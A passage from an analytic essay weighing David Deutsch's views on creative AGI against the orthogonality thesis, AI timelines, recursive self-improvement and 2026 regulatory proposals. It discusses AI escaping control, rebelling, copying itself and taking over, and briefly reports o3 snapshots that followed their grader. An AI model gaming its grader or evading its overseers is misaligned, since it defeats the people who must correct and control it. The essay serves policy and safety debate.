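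Pinker agreed that the machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asked why it would need unrestricted goals. Deutsch said that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and so would need values it could change. But an engineer who gives up steam for sunlight has changed only the means, and is still trying to generate electricity. The uranium example is a good argument against limiting what a creative system can think about, but it doesn't show that the system must be able to abandon its aim.

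People have also done creative work under extreme coercion. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner in a design bureau run by Stalin's secret police. Deutsch could fairly reply that Tupolev worked only because he was under guard, and that a captive AGI would look for a way out too. But Tupolev wanted to be free because he was human, and Pinker's question was whether a machine would want the same.

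Deutsch also argues that confining a person's creativity to a single obsession makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He considers this fortunate because it handicaps civilisation's enemies. It leaves his moral objection to enslaving an AGI intact but weakens his warning, since an AGI whose makers had crippled it this way would be easier to defeat if it rebelled.

### Bringing it up like a child

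The writer and podcaster Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked Deutsch about machines that escape human control. Deutsch compared this to the worry parents have always had about wayward teenagers, and said it was "racist" to think AIs more dangerous than humans. (By "AI" he meant what he now calls AGI.) He argued that an AGI would begin with our culture, because its makers have no other to give it, and would change that culture's values when it thought it could improve them.

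Deutsch's idea of upbringing is more permissive than most parents would accept. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Naval said he would forcibly stop his child from taking fentanyl. Deutsch pointed out that society already uses force to keep drugs from children, and many take them anyway. He thinks people learn only by creating understanding for themselves. He is right that force often fails, but we can't tell from this how many more children would take drugs without it.

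The comparison with children also leaves out some reasons why upbringing usually works. Children are weak while they are learning, so parents have years to correct mistakes before a child can do much damage. Children also inherit dispositions such as attachment and pity. Deutsch thinks inborn desires matter little because people revise them, and his favourite example is the parachutist who turns a fear of heights into fun. But the fun depends on the fear, so this revision builds on what the person inherited. An AGI might start with quite different dispositions.

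Deutsch told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and that we could do better with AGIs if we took the problem seriously. Any estimate of that rate is based on long experience with human minds, so it is weak evidence about a new kind of mind.

### Would a superior mind be morally better?

Some of Deutsch's readers argue, more optimistically, that moral and scientific knowledge grow together, because ideas such as equality and liberty spread when people found better explanations. They conclude that a mind that surpassed us in physics should also surpass us in morality, and would understand why murder is wrong.

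Part of the reasoning is Deutsch's argument that if all our knowledge is conjectural, protecting the means of improving it matters more than protecting any particular belief. He concludes that institutions that suppress the growth of knowledge, including slavery, are wrong.

This may explain why open societies have made moral progress, but it does not show that clever individuals are good. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded the SS group that included the unit responsible for shooting more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar in two days in 1941. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likewise finds that intelligence does not seem to strongly affect gifted people's ethics.

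Deutsch could answer that Nazi Germany had destroyed its tradition of criticism, and that errors grow when nobody can point them out. This is a reasonable defence of his own view, since he told Harris that no "magical force for good" prevents disasters. But it is incompatible with the readers' claim that a superior mind would be good simply because it was superior.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

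The main opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, including us. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

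Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that the orthogonality thesis depends on defining intelligence as skill in finding means to ends. Critical rationalists reject that definition because they think a mind that cannot question its aims is not a general intelligence.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a similar objection in 2021, arguing that a superintelligence better than us at everything would also be better at ethics, and would see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agreed that it could consider the question, but argued that it would judge other goals by its only criterion, the number of paperclips. Switching to preserving ecosystems, for example, would usually produce fewer paperclips, so it would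 keep its goal.

Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. Switching goals would then lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker switches. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) presents cases of this kind. They refute only a strong version of the thesis, which holds that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment.

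Deutsch rejects the idea that a mind has a fixed underlying goal. He told Harris that morality is a form of knowledge, which grows by correcting errors, and that any part of it can change. Häggström concedes that his own argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal. He also suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want.

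People do abandon aims they once held dear, which gives Deutsch some support. But a man who joins a violent cult has also revised his goals, so the ability to change them does not guarantee improvement. According to Häggström, improvement would be guaranteed if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Deutsch believes in moral truth and in our ability to get closer to it, but people often do what they know to be wrong.

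Even a perfectly moral AI might destroy humanity. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that if pleasure were all that mattered, a moral superintelligence would have reason to convert human brains into matter that feels more pleasure. Deutsch himself told Harris that he could imagine situations in which it would be right for humanity to commit suicide.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis. It claims that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values are completely separate in living things. But an AI shaped by training in a similar way might have values that suit its training rather than us, as the o3 snapshots that followed their grader suggest.

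### Speed and memory

Deutsch thinks AGIs would never be to us what we are to insects, mainly because he believes minds differ only in speed and memory. On this view, people could understand anything an AGI understood, with extra hardware if necessary. He likes to quote Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A critic in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected that computing something is different from understanding it. The critic said that with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, he could work out an enormous value of the fast-growing Ackermann function without understanding the result.

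In a conflict, speed can matter more than range. A person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a chess program's calculation, but if the program takes ten billion steps to choose a move, the person would need more than 300 years at one step a second. Häggström (2022) complained in a discussion on his blog that Deutsch is so "seduced by his own abstractions" that he forgets such practical matters.

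Harris imagined machines that think a million times faster than we do, and so do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that they would first have done one year of thinking, and would then want to take us along with them. In his view, we could adopt their ideas if they were better than ours or talk them out of the bad ones, but at that speed a year of thinking takes only about 32 seconds.

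Deutsch answered that computers would take years to do this before any could do it in minutes, and that people could add the same technology to their brains. Harris doubted that brain implants would be ready in time. Deutsch's own theory gives another reason to doubt his answer. If AGI requires a new idea about software, companies will go on building faster computers until someone has it, and the first AGI could run on all that hardware at once. A later breakthrough may therefore arrive less gradually.

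A fast-thinking AI would still have to wait for experiments in the physical world, as Deutsch and Pinker agreed. That would slow its progress in biology or engineering much more than in writing software or finding security flaws, where the experiments run on computers.

### Copies and votes

Deutsch also thinks people exaggerate the danger of AGIs copying themselves. Two copies of an AGI on one computer would each get half the memory and processing power. He thinks an AGI should own the computer it runs on, so it would have to earn the money for another before making a copy.

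How much the cost of computers slows the spread of an AGI depends on how fast it can earn. If each copy could buy a computer for another copy every year, one AGI would become about a billion in 30 years. If each copy could do so every month, that would take two and a half years, provided that factories could keep up. The cost also limits only an AGI that has to buy its own computers. Companies already pay to run many copies of one model at once, as Anthropic did with the 60 copies of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

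Deutsch accepts that a billion copies of an AGI would create a problem for the rule of one person, one vote. He thinks we could adjust the rules with goodwill, and notes that children and foreign residents have human rights without the vote. This is sensible, but it means he would accept some special restrictions on AGIs even after the breakthrough.

Copying could also weaken error correction, the feature of open societies on which Deutsch relies most. Citizens catch one another's mistakes partly because they differ in upbringing, interests and temperament. Identical copies of an AGI would start with the same blind spots, though experience might later make them diverge. Deutsch estimates that 100 million children would include at most about one dangerous person, but 100 million copies of a dangerous AGI would all be dangerous at first.

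### Who would recognise the moment?

Deutsch thinks that training a system to obey and deleting unwanted versions of it are ordinary engineering until the system becomes creative, after which they are oppression. Similarly, Emmett Shear of the AI company Softmax says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* that something people steer without letting it steer them back is a tool if it is a machine and a slave if it is a being. Anyone who accepts this distinction needs a way to tell which kind of system they have.

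Deutsch expects that "we'll know an AGI when we see one", although he denies that any behavioural test could establish that a system is one. He also thinks that testing an AGI during its development could be immoral. Altman's imagined GPT-8, with its theory of quantum gravity, would convince him, but only after it had done the work. If the model had really chosen the problem, it would already have been a person during that work, while its developers were still treating it as a product.

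The developers of a creative AI would have the best evidence that it was a person and the strongest motive to deny it, because they could no longer own or sell a system recognized as a person. In 2022 Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly said that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Deutsch would presumably think Lemoine was wrong, but an employee who was right might be dismissed too. Asking the system would not settle the question, because it might claim to be a person whether or not it was one.

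Deutsch told Pinker that when we are on the brink of AGI, we will have to change our laws, including those on education. But if nobody can predict the breakthrough, or if it comes as an accidental jump to universality, we may not know we are on the brink.

Some safeguards avoid the problem because they restrict actions rather than thoughts. An open society limits who may handle dangerous viruses and requires banks to check for fraud, and nobody thinks this makes laboratory staff or bankers slaves. Developers could keep an AI system out of virus laboratories or monitor its financial transactions, whether it was a tool or a person. Recognising when a system has become a person matters much more if the safeguard is training that aims to make disobedience unthinkable.

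The philosopher Will MacAskill suggested a compromise in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He would train advanced AI systems to be very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. The pay would cost little if the systems turned out to be tools, and if they were people, they would have a reason to cooperate. Deutsch would probably welcome the pay and the contracts but object to the training, because the systems would not be choosing their own attitude to risk.

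## If a breakthrough is missing, is precaution premature?

Suppose Deutsch is right that building a creative machine requires an idea nobody has had yet, and that only a creative machine could be a dangerous agent. We would still have to choose between preparing for such a machine now and waiting until someone has the idea. The timing premise favours waiting, because the idea is unknown and nobody can predict when it will come. Defenders of this premise rely on an argument Popper made about history.

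### Popper on predicting future knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell the future of society. As a young man he had briefly accepted the Marxist version of it. He summarised his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), as quoted by Masrani in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. It has five steps:

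1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes forecasts in the way physics does.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

Popper considered the second step decisive. If someone could work out today exactly what scientists will discover next year, the discovery would have happened today. Using a method he credited to Alan Turing, he also formally proved that no person or computer can predict all of its own future results. For example, a machine that can answer only yes or no cannot correctly say whether its next answer will be "no", because either answer would be wrong. An observer outside the machine might predict its answer easily, but nobody can observe human knowledge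 from outside.

The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, which draws on Brett Hall's videos, uses this argument against *AI 2027*. According to the post, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues cannot defend the scenario by saying that only its dates may be wrong, because even with different dates it would still assume that the necessary discoveries will come.

Masrani adds a distinction between laws and trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravity holds everywhere and always, but a trend can stop at any time. For example, extending a toddler's rate of growth for fifty years would greatly overestimate the adult's height.

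These arguments rule out less than they may seem to. Popper accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold, and he ruled out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. Although we cannot know the content of a discovery in advance, we can sometimes predict that someone will make it. For example, Häggström predicted that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, though he had no proof himself.

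The futurist Ramez Naam foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did, according to the introduction to his AI essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Much of that boom came from improvements nobody had made when he predicted it, and he didn't need to know what they would be.

Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Masrani that forecasts of AI differ from forecasts of the climate only in degree. Masrani replied that climate scientists can rely on physical laws. But emissions depend on politics and inventions, so climate scientists estimate how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions. AI forecasters can also make conditional predictions, but on weaker grounds, because no law of physics connects more computing power to a particular ability.

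### Popper's argument also forbids saying the idea is far off

If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can predict that the missing idea won't be found next year. *Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem* argues that any forecast of AGI must leave a gap for human discovery and that we cannot know the size of the gap beforehand, which means it could be very small.

Some of Deutsch's readers object to predictions about AI but overlook that the same objection applies to their own. *AGI isn't close* uses Popper and Deutsch to dismiss fears of AGI as prophecy, but its title is also a forecast. The post that criticises *AI 2027* predicts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment, which is a claim about history that future discoveries could affect.

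In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch accepted that we might be only one idea away from AGI, though he thought it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. He also thinks that programming creativity would not be difficult once someone understood it. If he is right on both points, we might have very little warning before AGI arrives.

Computing power might not cause much delay either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Foom and doom 1* estimated that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which would cost about $200,000 today and perhaps $30,000 in five years. If that is right, a small company could afford many experiments with a new idea.

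Physicists have misjudged how far off a breakthrough was before. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran in 1942. Fusion researchers have made the opposite mistake, expecting commercial power stations decades too soon. We can't infer from either case when someone will have the missing idea about creativity, but Rutherford's shows that an expert's confidence that something is far off can be poor evidence that it is.

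The timing premise therefore needs more support than the claim that the breakthrough is unpredictable. Its defenders have to show either that the breakthrough probably won't come soon, which they can't predict if they accept Popper's argument, or that preparing for it would be useless or too burdensome.

### Researchers who think the missing ideas may come soon

Several leading researchers agree that something is missing, but they think the gap is a technical problem they can work on. Hassabis has said AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, and in March 2025 he expected AGI within five to ten years. Sutton thinks the largest gap is the ability to keep learning after training, which he considers fixable.

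Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong route. He left Meta in 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, co-founded a company called Ndea in 2025 to combine deep learning with automated search for programs. These companies show that capable, well-funded people are already looking for a breakthrough, but they are weak evidence that one is near, because founders have reasons to sound optimistic.

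Altman also expects another big idea. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus reports that Altman bet someone will find a new network design that improves on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling alone won't produce AGI, treats this as a retreat. But Altman recommended using AI to look for the breakthrough, so he was not suggesting a long wait.

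Scott Alexander addresses the timing premise directly in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and asks how long a replacement might take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has already lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

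t / (T + t)

Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9+3), or 25 per cent. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years ago, so the chance of an advance that big within five years is 5/(16+5), or about 24 per cent.

The answer depends on when we start counting. Deutsch could object that the missing idea is an understanding of creativity rather than a better network design. Counting from Turing's paper on thinking machines, published 76 years ago, gives a 5/81 chance, or about 6 per cent, of finding it within five years. Counting from 1739, when Hume began to publish his work on induction, gives less than 2 per cent. The rule gives us no way to choose between these dates.

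Alexander also argues that a new idea would spread quickly. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent building larger models, which companies now have the computers to do much faster. He thinks companies have little reason to bet on a replacement while language models keep improving, but if progress stopped, he expects they would need only a few months to find one among the proposals they already have. Deutsch could accept that companies would move quickly once they had the idea, but he would deny that it is already among their proposals.

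### AI systems that do AI research

AI itself might also speed up the search. In May, Clark (2026) estimated in *Import AI 455* that there was about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but that AI research seldom needs them. The transformer was one of the rare exceptions. Developers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again.

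Clark gave examples of how well AI already does this kind of work. When AI agents fine-tuned small models for particular tests, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions made by human researchers. In another test, Claude Mythos Preview made a program for training a small language model run 52 times as fast on average, while a person would take four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. A computer can check the results of both tasks, which suits AI.

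In October Clark revised his forecast after seeing the year's mathematical results and the TasteVal scores for research judgement. He now thinks full self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He co-founded Anthropic, which stands to gain if people believe this. But he also said what would count against his forecast, as Popper recommended. If AI has not automated AI research by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that human invention will have to fix.

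Even if Deutsch is right that current AI cannot have the missing idea, AI systems could still help people look for it by running experiments, writing software and searching the literature.

Naam doubts that the process would run away. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version, suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total gain from one initial improvement is then

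1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs, r is 0.2 and the initial improvement eventually grows by only 25 per cent. If r is 0.1, it grows by 11 per cent. At r = 1 or more, the gains never die out.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026) describes Naam's argument that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that returns to research diminish, that faster progress needs exponentially more resources, and that progress has not yet accelerated. Smith contrasts this with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that progress there had accelerated in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in computing power. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Smith warns that outsiders can't easily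 check the assessment because it uses private data and Anthropic's own measure of capability.

Other researchers have found reasons to doubt a runaway. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) shows mathematically that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. If each new model still took a month to train, progress could be extremely fast, but it would not approach infinity at a fixed date. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that self-improvement is happening but won't lead to a fast takeoff.

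Economists and METR researchers have modelled several possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments. Two of the researchers wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the evidence for any of these was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The case for precaution does not depend on how this dispute turns out, because a system could be dangerous without improving itself at a runaway pace. Even if Naam's slower forecast is right, some safeguards might take longer to build than the time available.

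### An example of lead time

To see how lead time matters, suppose useful safeguards take five years to build. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance, independent of earlier years, that someone finds the missing idea, and a creative machine follows immediately. These figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The chance that nobody finds the idea in five years is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. If work on safeguards starts today, the probability that the breakthrough arrives first is therefore

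1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

| Chance of the breakthrough each year | It arrives first if work starts now | It arrives first if work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% |

If we wait until someone has the idea, the safeguards will certainly come too late. Waiting five years adds about 17.5 percentage points to the risk at the higher rate and 4.7 points at the lower one. Those figures are the chance that the idea arrives in years six to ten, when we would be prepared only if we had started early.

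To compare this with the cost, we need more assumptions. Suppose a breakthrough without safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and that the safeguards would prevent half of such disasters. At the higher rate, starting now prevents an expected loss of

0.175 × 0.10 × 0.5 × $10 trillion ≈ $88 billion

At the lower rate, the figure is about $23 billion. Either figure would justify a large research programme whose extra cost was below it, but not a five-year halt to AI development if the halt cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars in lost products and discoveries.

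The example assumes that people can design useful safeguards before they know how the machine works. If they can't, the money spent on starting early is wasted. Some safeguards, such as secure computer networks, will probably be useful for any machine, but others may depend on details nobody knows yet.

### Comparing the choices without probabilities

Deutsch would reject both the 5 per cent and the 1 per cent figures. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that when new knowledge will strongly affect an outcome, no good explanation can predict even its probability. People in 1900 did not think the internet was unlikely, because they had no concept of it.

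The missing idea is a little different, because we already know what it would enable someone to build. But he is right that nothing in the example justifies either number. Lindy's Law puts the chance of the idea arriving in the next five years at under 2 per cent if we start counting from Hume, and 36 per cent if we start from the transformer. We can't base an estimate on how often similar ideas have arrived either, because Deutsch thinks there has never been one.

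Even without estimating when the breakthrough will come, we can compare preparing now with waiting by asking what would happen if each turned out to be a mistake. If we prepare and the breakthrough takes a century, we lose money and perhaps some progress, but we can stop at any time. If we wait and it comes next year, we may have no time to prepare and may be unable to undo the harm. This favours precautions that are inexpensive and easy to reverse.

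RAND, an American research institute, applies similar reasoning to national strategy. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, it advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. This approach fits Popper's preference for what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which governments make small changes, look for unintended effects and correct them.

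This method can't tell us how much to spend, and it can justify almost anything if we compare only the worst cases. Someone who imagines that AI might kill everyone could support a permanent ban, while someone who imagines that only AI could save us from the next pandemic could oppose any delay. We still have to criticise those stories and ask which has the better explanation behind it. If Deutsch is right that a creative AI would be about as dangerous as other people, being unprepared would do less harm.

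### The case against early restraint

Deutsch objects more broadly to the precautionary principle, which he describes in *The Beginning of Infinity* as the rule of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He calls this blind pessimism. The rule rests on the assumption that disasters come mainly from new knowledge, but people also die because they know too little. In 1796 Edward Jenner could not have known that his vaccine was safe, and a society that followed the rule strictly would have kept smallpox. Since some problems will always surprise us, Deutsch thinks our best protection is the knowledge and wealth to deal with them when they appear.

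This is a good argument against a rule that bans anything unproven. It is weaker against requiring tests before a model is released, because testing adds to our knowledge. It also assumes that we will still be able to correct our mistakes. Deutsch gives priority to protecting the means of correcting errors, so his own philosophy supports precaution against dangers that could destroy those means.

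Delay also means lost knowledge. If faster AI research would bring forward a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by one year would mean 100,000 more deaths. The loss could be smaller where other steps take longer. Clark pointed out in a lecture that a large number of new drugs is of little use if laboratories and hospitals can test only a handful. But few such limits apply to software or mathematics, where a slowdown would immediately mean fewer discoveries.

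Rules written for one machine can also fit another badly. In 1865 Parliament limited "road locomotives", mostly heavy steam engines, to four miles an hour in the countryside and two in towns. These limits still applied to the first light motor cars, until Parliament exempted them from the rules in 1896. A law designed for language models could burden a different kind of AI in the same way.

Precaution could also target the wrong systems. Governments often decide which models to regulate based on how much computing power their training uses, but if Deutsch is right, the first creative program might need very little. A limit on the largest training runs would then delay language models without delaying the breakthrough.

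The worry that regulation protects established companies is reasonable too. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of a company's revenue if it brings in $10 billion, but 20% if it is a start-up that brings in $10 million. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. But a small team could find Deutsch's missing idea, so the exemption would weaken any rule meant to guard against that discovery.

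### Which proposals depend on a creative AGI?

Most of the main proposals of 2026 concern systems like the current ones. On 29 September several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can check how a company tests its models and protects them from theft, whether or not any model is creative.

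The same is true of the resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that installs security fixes quickly is safer from criminals, faulty AI agents and any future machine. Deutsch should find this the easiest proposal to accept, because it helps people deal with problems nobody foresaw.

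Amodei proposes a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI #197* as a five-part vision for legislation. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

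None of these five measures needs a creative AGI to justify it. The tests and assessments can check for abilities that AI already has, such as hacking. The power to block training is harder to classify. If a government blocks training because tests have found a dangerous ability, the timing premise is irrelevant. If it does so because the next model might be creative, Deutsch's objections apply, since he thinks no behavioural test can detect creativity.

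The proposed wait concerns AI that automates AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 on the same subject, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark also called for deliberate pacing in his lecture, warning that we could lose control of the technology without careful oversight of AI-driven research.

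Someone who accepts the danger premise will see less need for pacing, because automated research would then produce only better tools, and the remaining reasons for pacing would be misuse and accidents. But training has already given models goals their developers did not intend, and each generation could pass such faults to the next. Clark considers an alignment method that is 99.9 per cent accurate each time a model builds its successor. Its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations (0.999^50) and about 61 per cent after 500. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, so it is also an argument for leaving time between generations to find and correct them.

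Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants to go further. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. His forecast is open to Popper's objection about predicting the growth of knowledge, and a pause would sacrifice much more than a 60-day wait would. But he is worried about AI that companies may soon build with current methods, so proving that a creative AGI is far off would not answer that worry unless the danger premise were also true.

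| Proposal | What it is meant to prevent | Does it depend on a creative AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits under the White House Accord | Poor testing and weak security | No |
| Resilience measures | Harm from any source | No |
| Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing | Dangerous abilities and behaviour in new models | No |
| Government power to block training | Training that creates serious risks | Only if the reason is a possible creativity breakthrough |
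| A 60 to 90 day wait, or tools for pacing | Loss of control as AI automates AI research | No, but the case is weaker if the danger premise is true |
| A pause until alignment improves | An AI takeover | No, but it needs the danger premise to be false |

Deutsch's proposal to give AGIs full human rights depends on a creative AGI more than any of these do. Legislation can take years, so lawmakers who waited for the breakthrough would be too late to protect the first AGIs.
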